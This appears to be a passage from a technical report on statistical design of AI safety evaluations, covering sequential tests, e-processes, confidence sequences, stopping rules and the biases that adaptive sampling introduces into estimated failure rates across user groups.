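JailbreakBench also shows why an evaluator might want a verdict on each group as well as an average. The model refused most requests reliably, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time. Kher and colleagues argue that their distributions stay valid when the evaluator uses earlier answers to choose the next prompt, a claim discussed in the section on designing adaptive tests.

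### Testing whether any group exceeds the limit

A global test measures the evidence against the hypothesis that every group is within the limit. Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Experiments*, study this problem for trials that only need to show that some treatment works for somebody. They found that a global test places far weaker conditions on how the experimenter chooses samples than best-arm identification does. For the main version of their test, sampling each arm twice at the start is enough.

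This version uses a pooled statistic. For each run, the evaluator subtracts the limit from the outcome and divides by the group's standard deviation. The evaluator then sums the results and divides by the square root of the number of runs. If every group is within the limit, each run adds zero or less on average, no matter how the evaluator chooses the next group. A statistic above 1.64 is therefore evidence that some group exceeds the limit, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

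This test's power, its chance of detecting a group that really is above the limit, depends heavily on the allocation. In the running example, equal allocation would give a pooled statistic of about −4.5, because the clean runs in A and B outweigh the failures in D. The bandit's allocation of 100, 100, 200 and 1,600 runs would give about 10.6. That allocation is close to ideal for this test, although it made the estimate of P much worse.

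Imbens and colleagues recommend sampling the arm with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, the distance above the limit divided by the standard deviation. Their algorithm, SN-UCB, adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated ratio and picks the highest. In one simulation with ten arms and 250 samples, the arms with the highest averages were also the noisiest. At one effect size, SN-UCB detected an effect about 75% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard bandit designed to find the highest average and 26% for equal allocation. When only one arm had an effect and all were equally noisy, the standard bandit and Thompson sampling did better than SN-UCB with the pooled statistic.

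For pass/fail runs with the same limit for every group, the distinction disappears. Above the limit, the ratio (p − L) / √(p(1 − p)) always rises with p, so the group that fails most often also provides the strongest evidence, and an ordinary bandit samples the right group. If the limits differ, it can sample the wrong one. Suppose the limit is 0.5% for children and 3% for adults. A group of children with a 3% failure rate has a ratio of 0.15, and a group of adults with a 5% rate has a ratio of 0.09. The children provide stronger evidence, but a bandit that counts failures would sample the adults more.

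The pooled statistic does not identify which group is above the limit, and the evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance. Imbens and colleagues also offer a maximum statistic, for which the evaluator computes a test statistic for each arm and compares the largest with a stricter cutoff. This identifies the group and allows early stopping, but it covers only arms that have had at least an equal share of the planned samples. With 2,000 planned runs and four strata, the evaluator could not flag D until after 500 runs on D, which would have produced about 75 failures.

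Both statistics rely on approximations that suit large samples and outcomes that vary reasonably. In simulations with no effect, the pooled statistic gave a false alarm 2.5% to 6.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%, but one version of the maximum statistic reached 9.3%. Those simulations did not include outcomes as rare as failures in A. If A has no failures, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and calculating the pooled statistic requires dividing by zero. To correct this, Imbens and colleagues propose adding a margin to each standard deviation, which somewhat reduces power.

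*Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) avoids these approximations. The evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each run, bets part of the current money that the assistant will fail. The odds are fair for a group whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. With a 3% limit and a stake of 10% of the current money, a pass multiplies the money by 0.9 and a failure multiplies it by 4.23. For a group at the limit, the evaluator's money therefore stays the same on average, since 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 4.23 ≈ 1.

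If all groups are within the limit, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Once it does, the evaluator can stop and conclude that some group is above the limit. Three failures in the first 15 runs would be enough (4.23³ × 0.9¹² = 21.4). The 5% bound holds for any number of runs, however small, and for any way of choosing the next stratum from past results. Statisticians call a record of winnings like this an e-process, and the next section explains why it allows the evaluator to stop at any time.

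The speed of the test depends on which strata the evaluator samples. With the best possible stakes, reaching 20 dollars would take about 23 runs on average when sampling only D, about 520 when sampling only C, and about 90 when rotating through all four strata and betting only on C and D. An evaluator who has to learn the right stakes along the way needs more runs in each case.

Sandoval and colleagues also provide an allocation rule, SPRUCE, which picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on the growth rate of the money. They proved that when the evaluator demands very strong evidence, SPRUCE needs about as many samples as a method given the best arm and stake from the start. In a simulated medical trial with a false-alarm risk of 0.1%, SPRUCE needed on average about 44% as many samples as testing the arms in rotation or at random.

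SPRUCE would be much less efficient with the 3% limit because its confidence bound widens as the limit gets lower. With the standard settings from the proof, the allowance for a stratum after 500 runs would be about 2.8, while the growth rate for D is only 0.13, so SPRUCE would test all four strata almost equally. Since the betting test is valid under any allocation, the evaluator can combine it with Thompson sampling instead. For rare failures, that seems a better choice than the statistics of Imbens and colleagues, which work better when outcomes are graded scores without a fixed upper bound.

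### When the groups are not known in advance

All these methods need a list of strata. A group that fails too often may be missing from the list, for example because it is a combination of traits that nobody thought to test. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, search for such groups during the test. Their audit tries to disprove the hypothesis that the system meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases, however the subgroup is defined.

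Their automated auditor converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After every scored answer, it retrains a set of small neural networks to predict where the system will fail. It then draws the next question from the 5% of cases where it expects the system to do worst. If it can't find a group of that size below the minimum accuracy, it explores cases where the predicted accuracy is low or uncertain.

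The test is again a bet. After each answer, it computes the ratio of the outcome's probability under a lower accuracy to its probability under the minimum accuracy, and it multiplies these ratios together. The most successful version estimates the lower accuracy from the results so far. It also splits its stake among bets that start at different times, so that the auditor's early guesses don't use up the whole stake before the auditor has found a weak spot.

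In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated which ones a model would get right. They set the minimum acceptable accuracy at 85%. Accuracy in biology and physics always met this threshold, while accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the most severe case to 60–77% in the mildest. Each audit could score up to 250 answers, and they repeated each setting 100 times. The adaptive auditor detected the weakness much more often than sampling evenly from the known subject areas did. An auditor that knew the weak area from the start could need as few as 15 to 25 answers.

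The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories, such as housing and mental health. The model agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category, and 11 categories were below the minimum of 83%. The auditor was not given the categories but still sampled the weak ones more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). The best version of the test again detected the problem more often and with fewer notes than the others, except for an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

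These failures were much more frequent than most safety failures. Even in the mildest GPQA case, the model got 23% to 40% of chemistry questions wrong, against a limit of 15%. Detecting that stratum C exceeds the tolerated rate takes about 520 runs even if the auditor tests nothing else, so audits of 20 or 50 conversations can be expected to find only severe problems.

The 5% minimum group size can also hide small failing groups. D has only 2% of users, but its failure rate is so high that any group of 5% containing all of D would exceed a 3% limit. A group with the same failure rate but only 0.5% of users could go unnoticed, because the safe users counted with it could bring the average below the limit. An auditor that writes its own test cases instead of drawing them from real use also can't be sure how common the failing group is among real users.

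### When the test flags no group

If a global test ends without an alarm, some groups may still exceed the tolerated rate. Under equal allocation, even group C, whose true failure rate is 5%, has about a 30% chance of producing too few failures in 500 runs to show that its rate exceeds 3%.

Zhou and colleagues use a second test to try to draw a stronger conclusion in this case. The test assumes that the auditor will eventually settle on a failing group. If enough good results come in after an agreed number of runs, the test rejects this assumption and the system passes the audit. Whether a system passes depends on the auditor as well as the system. In the GPQA experiment, audits with a plan fixed in advance often passed models that had a real weakness in chemistry, because they rarely tested where the weakness was. Zhou and colleagues proved that passing implies the absence of failing groups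 only in the limit of a very long audit, and only if the auditor is certain to find such a group when one exists. They warn against claiming general robustness based on a weak auditor.

To show that a group is safe, an evaluator has to start from the opposite assumption, that the group is above the limit, and test it until the results rule that out. Some groups will not be shown to be either above or within the limit, and the evaluator should report them as undecided. The evaluator can claim that all groups are within the limit only if each one passes its own test at the 5% level. The level doesn't need to be stricter to account for the number of groups, because the claim can be wrong only if a group that is above the limit has passed.

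With a 3% limit, clearing a group takes at least 99 runs, even if none of them fails, so 2,000 runs can clear at most 20 groups. If the evaluator divided the runs evenly among 40 groups, a group with no failures in its 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

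## Deciding when to stop testing

An evaluator with a limited budget can stop testing a group once its result is clear and use the remaining runs on groups whose results are still uncertain. A stopping rule sets when to end testing, based on the results so far. The evaluator may need separate stopping rules for each group, for the whole evaluation and for individual conversations.

An evaluator can stop testing a stratum once the results show whether its failure rate is above or below the limit, or once the estimate is precise enough. When to stop the whole evaluation depends on its aim. To block a release, the evaluator can stop at the first stratum shown to be above the limit, but to approve one, they need a result for every stratum. If the aim is a precise estimate of P, the evaluator has to combine the strata in one interval, as covered in the section on designing adaptive tests. Cutting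 a conversation short avoids running its later turns but leaves its outcome unknown.

### Repeated looks at the same data

Suppose a group's true failure rate is exactly 3%. The evaluator plans to flag the group if an ordinary 95% lower bound on its failure rate is above 3%. If the evaluator checks only once, after 100 runs, a flag requires at least seven failures, which happens by chance about 3% of the time.

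Now suppose the evaluator checks the bound after every run and flags the group at the first opportunity. A failure on the first run is enough to flag the group, as are two failures in the first 12 runs or three in the first 27. The chance of a false alarm in the first 100 runs is 14%, and about half of these false alarms come in the first 12.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of looks at the data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the standard figures in 1969, for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks. With an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, the chance is 14% after five looks, 19% after 10, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. If testing continues without limit, a false alarm is eventually certain.

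An evaluator who needs only a few looks at the data can plan them in advance and use wider intervals. For five equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 method makes each interval 23% wider, which keeps the overall risk of error at 5%. But the method relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when a group has had only one or two failures.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every observation. His sequential probability ratio test chooses between two rates fixed in advance, for example 1% and 5%. After each run, the evaluator updates the ratio

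(probability of the results if the rate is 5%) / (probability of the results if the rate is 1%)

The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction stops testing and concludes that the failure rate is 5% when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, or that it is 1% when the ratio falls to 1/19.

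These thresholds limit errors because any sequence of results that ends with a ratio of 19 or more is at least 19 times as likely when the true rate is 5% as when it is 1%. The test is therefore at least 19 times as likely to accept 5% when the true rate is 5% as when it is 1%, since its chance of accepting 5% is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. No probability exceeds 1, so the chance of accepting 5% when the true rate is 1% is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. The same argument limits the other error.

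With no failures, the likelihood ratio reaches 1/19 after 72 runs (0.9596^72 = 0.051). With two failures and six passes, it is 25 × 0.9596^6 = 19.5, so two failures within the first eight runs are enough to accept the high rate.

| Failures so far | Accept 1% if this many runs are complete | Accept 5% if the latest failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
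| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

Each further failure moves both boundaries 40 runs later. On average, the test takes about 113 runs if the true rate is 1% and 79 if it is 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 181 runs. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average, whether the true rate is 1% or 5%. The actual risk of wrongly concluding that the rate is 5% is only 2.9%, because the last failure usually pushes the ratio well past 19.

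The test gives little information about failure rates between 1% and 3%. A group with a true rate of 2.5% would take about 155 runs on average, and the two verdicts would be about equally likely. A verdict of 1% also doesn't prove that a group is below a 3% limit, since a group that fails 3% of the time has an 11% chance of completing 72 runs without a failure.

### E-processes

Wald's ratio is an e-process, a quantity that measures evidence against a hypothesis and allows testing to stop at any time. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and, if the hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 whenever the evaluator chooses to stop. If the true rate is 1%, each run multiplies Wald's ratio by an average of 0.99 × 0.9596 + 0.01 × 5 = 1. The money in Sandoval and colleagues' betting test is also an e-process.

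If the hypothesis is true, the value of an e-process when the evaluator stops is at most 1 on average. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were 6%, an evaluator who stopped on reaching 20 would get an average of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. The 5% limit holds however many times the evaluator looks at the results, and whether or not the number of runs was fixed in advance.

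An evaluator can judge a group against a 3% limit by placing two bets at once. The first is against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 3% or more, with 1% as the alternative. Each pass multiplies the bet's value by 0.99 / 0.97, and each failure multiplies it by 1/3. The second is against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 3% or less, with 5% as the alternative. Here each pass multiplies the value by 0.95 / 0.97, and each failure multiplies it by 5/3. Testing in the group ends when the value of either bet reaches 20.

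The table compares this test with Wald's in the running example. The figures are approximate averages, and those for C and D allow for overshoot on the last failure.

| Stratum | True rate | Runs to choose between 1% and 5% | Runs for a verdict on the 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 78 | 165 |
| B | 1% | 113 | 325 |
| C | 5% | 79 | 550 |
| D | 15% | 18 | 55 |
| All | 1.04% | 288 | 1,095 |

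Reaching the four verdicts takes about 1,100 runs on average. The fixed plan in the previous section needed 1,390 and assumed the evaluator knew the true rates. But the number of runs varies a lot between tests, and Stratum C would need more than 1,000 roughly one time in eight, so the evaluator should set a maximum number of runs for each stratum.

A group that reaches its testing limit without a verdict stays undecided. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses the same three outcomes for single prompts. Its method samples answers until there is enough evidence that the prompt's error rate is within a tolerated level, there is enough evidence that it is above that level, or the sampling budget runs out. The system answers the user only in the first case.

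The bet above lets an evaluator stop at any time, but it takes more runs than a fixed plan. A fixed plan can clear a group after 99 clean runs, whereas the bet needs 147. If one run fails, the bet needs 202 runs in total, compared with 157 for a fixed plan that allowed for one failure from the start. An evaluator could also clear the group after 99 clean runs by betting everything on a pass each time, but a single failure would lose all the money.

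### Confidence sequences

An e-process tests one hypothesis. A confidence sequence gives a range for the failure rate after every run, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that every range contains the true rate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, connects the two. The evaluator places a bet against each possible failure rate and, for 95%, keeps the rates whose bets have not grown to 20 times their starting stake. Li, Li and Dai point out in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) that each range is also a valid ordinary confidence interval for its number of runs.

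*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a formula that works for any independent results between 0 and 1 with the same mean. If x_i is the result of run i and α is the accepted risk of error, the range after n runs is

Σ λ_i x_i / Σ λ_i ± (ln(2/α) + Σ λ_i² / 8) / Σ λ_i

where λ_i = min(1, √(8 ln(2/α) / (i ln(i + 1))))

and the sums run from 1 to n. The λ_i act as stakes and get smaller over time, so early runs count for somewhat more than late ones. The table compares this sequence with Hoeffding's interval, which rests on similar assumptions but is valid only for a number of runs fixed in advance. Both use a 5% risk of error.

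| Runs | Interval for a fixed number of runs | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±15.2 points | 1.12 |
| 500 | ±6.1 points | ±8.0 points | 1.32 |
| 2,000 | ±3.0 points | ±4.7 points | 1.54 |

Both intervals are too wide for rare failures. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, Hoeffding's interval assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4. The variance of a run in stratum B is about 0.01.

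Betting methods that adapt to the results do much better. In a simple version, the evaluator spreads the initial dollar evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 100%. After five failures in 500 runs, the resulting confidence sequence gives a range of 0.1% to 3.8%. This is almost twice as wide as the exact interval for a fixed 500 runs, which is 0.3% to 2.3%. It also includes 3%, although the bet designed for that limit would already have reached about 100 dollars. An evaluator with one limit in mind should bet against it directly, and use a confidence sequence to estimate the rate.

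The formula has to come from a source that proves it holds for every n. Mohandas gives a simpler bound, but if the true rate is 50%, that bound is certain to fall on the wrong side of it eventually.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

An evaluator who has no limit to compare the estimate against may want to stop once the estimate is precise enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a software package for this called optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). After each batch of results, optstop updates a Bayesian model and calculates a credible interval, a range that, according to the model, has a set probability (97% by default) of containing the true score. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points.

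The package applies this rule to single test items, which it may repeat several times, and to groupings such as one model on one task. A second rule ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score (pass/fail, ordered categories and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats, or 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, with an average of 81%. For pass/fail scores, the range was 59% to 84%. Scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

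Part of this saving comes from the ten repeats. In the two pass/fail settings with low and medium performance, optstop stopped after 318 and 815 trials, when every item had already appeared at least once. An evaluator who already uses a new profile for every run has fewer wasteful repeats to remove. Pilditch also expects smaller savings from leaner designs.

The difference of 0.006 measures how closely the early score agrees with the full run on the same items. Even when the two scores agree closely, a sample of 200 items can leave a standard error of up to 3.5 points for a score near 50%. The credible intervals also need caution, because in a separate simulation with known success rates, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, apart from extreme cases where every item had a rate of exactly 0 or 100%. Early stopping did not cause this shortfall, since the simulation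 used fixed numbers of trials. Optstop relies on the argument that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, which the section on designing adaptive tests examines.

Five points is also a very loose target when failures are rare. In a simpler Bayesian model that treats all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, 68 runs without a failure give a 97% interval from 0 to just under 5%. The rule would stop testing there, even though a failure rate of 3% is still well inside the interval.

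### A safeguard that depends on the scoring

Optstop has a safeguard against stopping before a rare event appears. When the estimated score is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of five percentage points, the interval then has to be narrower than one percentage point. In the simpler model, this would take 348 clean runs instead of 68.

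The safeguard works only for scores near the bottom of the scale. If the evaluator scores a harmful answer as 1, stratum A has a true score of 0.2%, and optstop should test it more cautiously. If the evaluator scores a safe answer as 1 instead, the same stratum has a true score of 99.8% and gets no extra testing. Many safety benchmarks report the share of safe answers, so their scores would be near the top of the scale, where the safeguard doesn't work.

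This conclusion about harms is an inference from the rule, but Pilditch's reasoning supports it. Pilditch designed the safeguard to catch rare successes on tasks a model can hardly do, and states that it does not apply when performance is high. Pilditch calls rare failures "less decision-relevant" when a model clearly can do the task. That may be reasonable when measuring mathematical ability, but a safety evaluator is usually looking for those rare failures.

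Scoring harm as 1 may not be enough. The safeguard was never triggered in the nine settings, because even the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data. In one case with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But in this experiment the safeguard applied to all scores below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so if optstop compares the estimate with the threshold, the default settings would have allowed the same early stop. An evaluator looking for rare harms should raise the threshold or, more simply, choose a target width well below the tolerated failure rate.

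The adaptive methods from earlier sections can conflict with optstop, which assumes that the order of items within a grouping carries no information. Pilditch recommends shuffling the items and warns that adaptive item selection, or a model that changes during the evaluation, may make the stopping decisions invalid. Using a surrogate to pick the riskiest profiles first would break the assumption about order. Choosing adaptively between strata should do less harm if each stratum is its own grouping and the evaluator draws profiles at random within it.

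### Cutting a conversation short

Some failures appear only after many turns, and the budget may not cover long conversations with every test user. Suppose 5% of conversations in a group fail within the first five turns and another 1% fail between turns 6 and 20. If the evaluator ends every conversation after turn 5 and counts the unfinished ones as safe, the estimated 20-turn failure rate will average 5% instead of 6%. Excluding the unfinished conversations would be much worse, because only failures would remain and the estimate would be 100%.

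The evaluator can instead continue a random quarter of the conversations that have not failed by the end of turn 5, and count each later failure four times. The estimate then averages 5% + 0.25 × 1% × 4 = 6%. This is the inverse-probability weighting from active testing, applied to the decision to continue. Conversations average about 8.6 turns instead of 19. The weights make each conversation less informative, so the evaluator needs more conversations, but reaching the same precision still takes about a third fewer turns in total. If 10% of conversations failed after turn 5 instead of 1%, this plan would need about 50% more turns than running every conversation to the end.

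*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem for repeated answers to a single prompt. The time to unsafe sampling is the number of answers a model generates until the first unsafe one. For each new prompt, the method predicts a lower bound on this number, and the bounds should hold for 90% of prompts. For example, if every run in stratum A independently fails with probability 0.2%, the best such bound is 53, because the first 52 runs are all clean 90% of the time.

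A well-behaved model may never produce an unsafe answer within the budget. For each prompt in a calibration set, a trained predictor therefore estimates how many answers the model would have to give to reach a modest chance of an unsafe one, such as 20%. The evaluator selects each prompt with a known probability, samples up to the estimated number of answers for each selected prompt, subject to a cap, and skips the rest. The analysis then weights each selected prompt by the inverse of its selection probability.

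Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimize the average weight within the budget. Each probability is proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers the prompt needs, unless it reaches 1. Neyman allocation uses the same rule for costs. Suppose 100 prompts need 100 answers each, another 100 need 400 each, and the budget is 20,000 answers. The evaluator would sample the prompts that need 100 answers with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/3, for an average weight of 2.25. With the same probability for every prompt, the average weight would be 2.5.

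In the main experiment, the small model Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions from a set of 99,442 prompts designed to measure toxic language. An automatic classifier labelled the toxic completions. The bounds from the optimised allocation held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. Bounds from a simpler allocation that ignored the prompts often failed at small budgets. The researchers did not check the classifier's labels against human judgement in this experiment.

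The evaluator has to fix the maximum number of answers for each prompt before seeing any answers, because changing it in response to them would invalidate the calibration. Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) introduced DAPRO, a method that allocates the budget dynamically for conversations with several turns.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends this work to tasks that arrive one after another. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent will need to complete a task. If the user stops early, PROBE continues the task in a separate test environment with a known probability, which depends on the remaining budget and earlier results. If it does not continue the task, it fills in the missing outcome with a predicted probability, and a correction keeps the result unbiased even if the prediction is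 wrong.

In experiments on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE gave tighter bounds than a simpler weighted method, and its coverage was closer to the 90% target. These experiments measured the time to success. Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same approach for unsafe behaviour but did not test it on harms.

Neither Davidov and colleagues nor Lotan and colleagues guarantees the 90% target for each group of users. Stratum D contains only 2% of users, so the bounds could be wrong for every user in D and still meet the target overall. An evaluator who needs reliable bounds for D would have to calibrate them on conversations from D alone, and budget for enough of them.

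## How adaptive testing distorts failure rates

An adaptive test gives the evaluator the number of runs and failures for each stratum. Dividing failures by runs can give a misleading failure rate for four reasons. The evaluator may pool strata in the wrong proportions. The algorithm may undersample a stratum that happened to show few failures early on. The evaluator may end the test when the observed rate is unrepresentative, or single out the group that looked worst by chance. Some of these errors make the assistant look less safe than it is, and others make it look safer.

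### Pooling runs from different strata

In the running example, pooling the runs from equal allocation gives a failure rate of 5.3%, while the true population rate is 1.04%. Pooling the bandit's 100, 100, 200 and 1,600 runs gives 12.6%, because 80% of them are in group D.

Comparing pooled rates can even make a worse version of the assistant look safer. Suppose a new version fails a fifth more often in every stratum, and the team tests it with 500 runs per stratum. Its pooled rate would be about 6.4%, compared with the old version's 12.6%, so it would seem to fail about half as often despite being worse for every group. The pooled rate also rises during a single test as the bandit moves its runs to D, which can make the assistant seem to be getting worse.

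The stratified estimate avoids this error as long as the evaluator draws profiles at random within each stratum. If the evaluator instead uses a surrogate to pick the riskiest profiles in D, the same error occurs within D, and the share weights cannot correct it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how large the gap can be. On a benchmark of difficult conversations, built around cases that earlier models handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's outputs broke the harassment policy. OpenAI warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average traffic. For conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, it estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially break the policy. The two measurements differ in other ways too, but a ratio of about 300 leaves little doubt that the choice of conversations matters.

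### Testing a stratum again only if it failed

The other three errors affect the observed rate within a single stratum, so share weights don't correct them. Suppose the true failure rate in a stratum is 20%, and an evaluator does one run, then a second only if the first fails.

If 100 evaluators each test a group with a true failure rate of 20%, and run a second test only when the first fails, then on average 80 see a pass and report 0%. Of the other 20, 16 pass the model on the second test and report 50%, and four see a second failure and report 100%. The average report is therefore 12%, not 20%. For a true rate of p, it is p(1 + p)/2.

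Together, the evaluators did 120 runs and saw 24 failures, exactly 20%. The individual runs are not biased. The average of the reports is too low because it weights every report equally, even though the reports of 0% are based on one run each and the others on two.

A bigger budget makes this rule worse. If the 20 evaluators who saw a failure continued for thousands of runs, their reported failure rates would settle near 20%. The other 80 would still report 0%, and the average would fall to 4%.

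More sensible rules introduce less bias. Suppose D's true failure rate is 15%, and the evaluator gives D 20 pilot runs, then another 180 only if at least two of the first 20 fail. About 82% of such tests continue, and their observed rates average 15.2%. The other 18% stop after the pilot, and their observed rates average 3.9%. Over all tests, D's observed rate averages 13.2%, which is below the true 15%.

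### Why bandits understate failure rates

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens with a wide class of algorithms. For a safety test in which each failure earns a reward, their theorem has four premises:

1. Each run in a stratum is an independent draw with the same probability of failure.
2. The algorithm exploits. Take two test histories that differ only in stratum k, which has had the same number of runs in both but more failures in one. If the algorithm would test k next in the history with fewer failures, it would also test k next in the other.
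3. When the algorithm does not test k, its choice among the remaining strata does not depend on k's results.
4. The evaluator decides before the test how many runs to hold in total and which stratum's rate to report.

The observed rate of every stratum is therefore, on average, at or below its true rate. The two are equal only if the number of runs in the stratum does not depend on the stratum's own results.

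The proof relies on the algorithm correcting early overestimates of a stratum's failure rate more than early underestimates. If stratum k starts with more failures than its true rate would suggest, the algorithm keeps testing it, and the new runs pull the observed rate back towards the true rate. If k starts with too few failures, the algorithm tests other strata instead, and k's observed rate stays too low. The third premise allows the proof to hold the other strata's results fixed and consider k alone. The theorem doesn't need this premise when there are only two strata.

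Nie and colleagues showed that the greedy rule, the greedy rule with occasional random choices, and lil'UCB (an algorithm for finding the best arm) all meet the theorem's conditions on the algorithm. They also extended the result to Thompson sampling. The theorem implies that treatments in a clinical trial look less effective than they are. Likewise, when a safety test counts failures as rewards, user groups look safer than they are, including the group with the highest failure rate.

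They also calculated the exact bias for a small test with two strata. The algorithm samples each stratum once, then takes a third sample from the one with more failures, using a fixed rule for ties. Suppose strata C and D have true failure rates of 5% and 15%. If ties go to D, the observed rates average 3.0% for C and 14.7% for D. If ties go to C, they average 4.6% and 8.9%. The stratum that loses ties gets another run only if it fails, whereas the other usually gets one anyway. So the bias depends less on a stratum's true failure rate than on how strongly its own results affect whether the algorithm samples it again.

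More exploration weakens this dependence. In simulations with three normally distributed arms and 500 samples, the bias for the best arm soon disappeared under lil'UCB. It persisted under the greedy rule because that rule sometimes permanently stops sampling the best arm. Some bias remained for the other arms under both algorithms.

The second premise fails for algorithms with a different aim. APT, the threshold algorithm from the section on tolerated rates, mostly tests strata whose observed rates are close to the limit. If C, which is above the limit, starts with too many failures, APT tends not to test it further, so the high rate stays in the record. C would therefore tend to look worse than it is, while B, which is below the limit, would tend to look safer than it is.

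### Stopping at a failure

Now suppose the evaluator tests C until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs. The true rate is 5%, but the average report is 15.8%. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula:

average report = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

One test in 20 fails on the first run, which gives a reported failure rate of 100%. These tests alone add five percentage points to the average reported rate, as much as the true rate itself. The relative error is larger when failures are rarer. For stratum A, with a true rate of 0.2%, the average reported rate would be 1.2%, about six times the true rate.

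This error can occur without a bandit algorithm. In Shin and colleagues' example, the experimenter alternates between two arms and stops at the first success in one of them. Less crude stopping rules also cause the error. Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe proved in 1968 that an observed mean is too high, on average, whenever the experimenter stops because that mean has crossed an upper boundary.

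A related error can occur without a stopping rule. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), a companion paper, describes "rewinding", where the analyst goes back to an earlier point in the data because of how the results looked there. A team that plots the failure rate during a test and reports its lowest point would understate the risk, even if it completed every planned run.

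### Reporting the group that looked worst

Suppose ten groups of users all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the evaluator runs 100 tests on each. The allocation is fixed and there is no early stopping, so each group's observed rate is unbiased. But if the evaluator reports only the highest observed rate, that rate averages 8.6%. With 500 runs per group, it averages about 6.5%.

This error is small in the running example because D's failure rate is so much higher than those of the other strata that D almost always has the highest estimate. The error is largest when many strata have similar failure rates and each has few runs.

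When a team releases the version of an assistant with the lowest estimated failure rate, that estimate tends to be too low. For example, if the team tests five versions that all have a true failure rate of 1.04%, using 2,000 proportionally allocated runs for each, the lowest of the five estimates will average about 0.78%.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, known as the winner's curse, in prompt tuning, where a program tries many prompts on benchmark questions and the developer reports the score of the best one. The researchers tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with two tuning methods and four search budgets. They scored all the candidate prompts on the same set of questions, separate from those used for tuning.

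The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a reference score, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Zhang and colleagues describe winner-based reporting as optimistic, but part of this gap exists because the best prompt really is better than the average one, not because of the winner's curse. The reference score is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, with almost equal weights. A prompt that scores five points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight.

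Comparing two of their other reporting methods gives a better idea of the size of the winner's curse. One picks the winner and scores it on the same questions. The other picks the winner on some of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over repeated splits. The first method's scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This difference may slightly overstate the curse, because a winner picked on fewer questions is more likely to be the wrong one.

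In a separate simulation, the optimism grew with the number of candidates. A safety evaluator who searches hundreds of user groups for the worst one should expect the same effect, although Zhang and colleagues studied only prompts.

### When several errors occur together

Shin and colleagues wrote *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* partly as a reply to Nie and colleagues, whose title they consider misleading for practitioners. The theorem about negative bias holds when the experimenter fixes both the total number of samples and the reported arm in advance, but many real tests fix neither.

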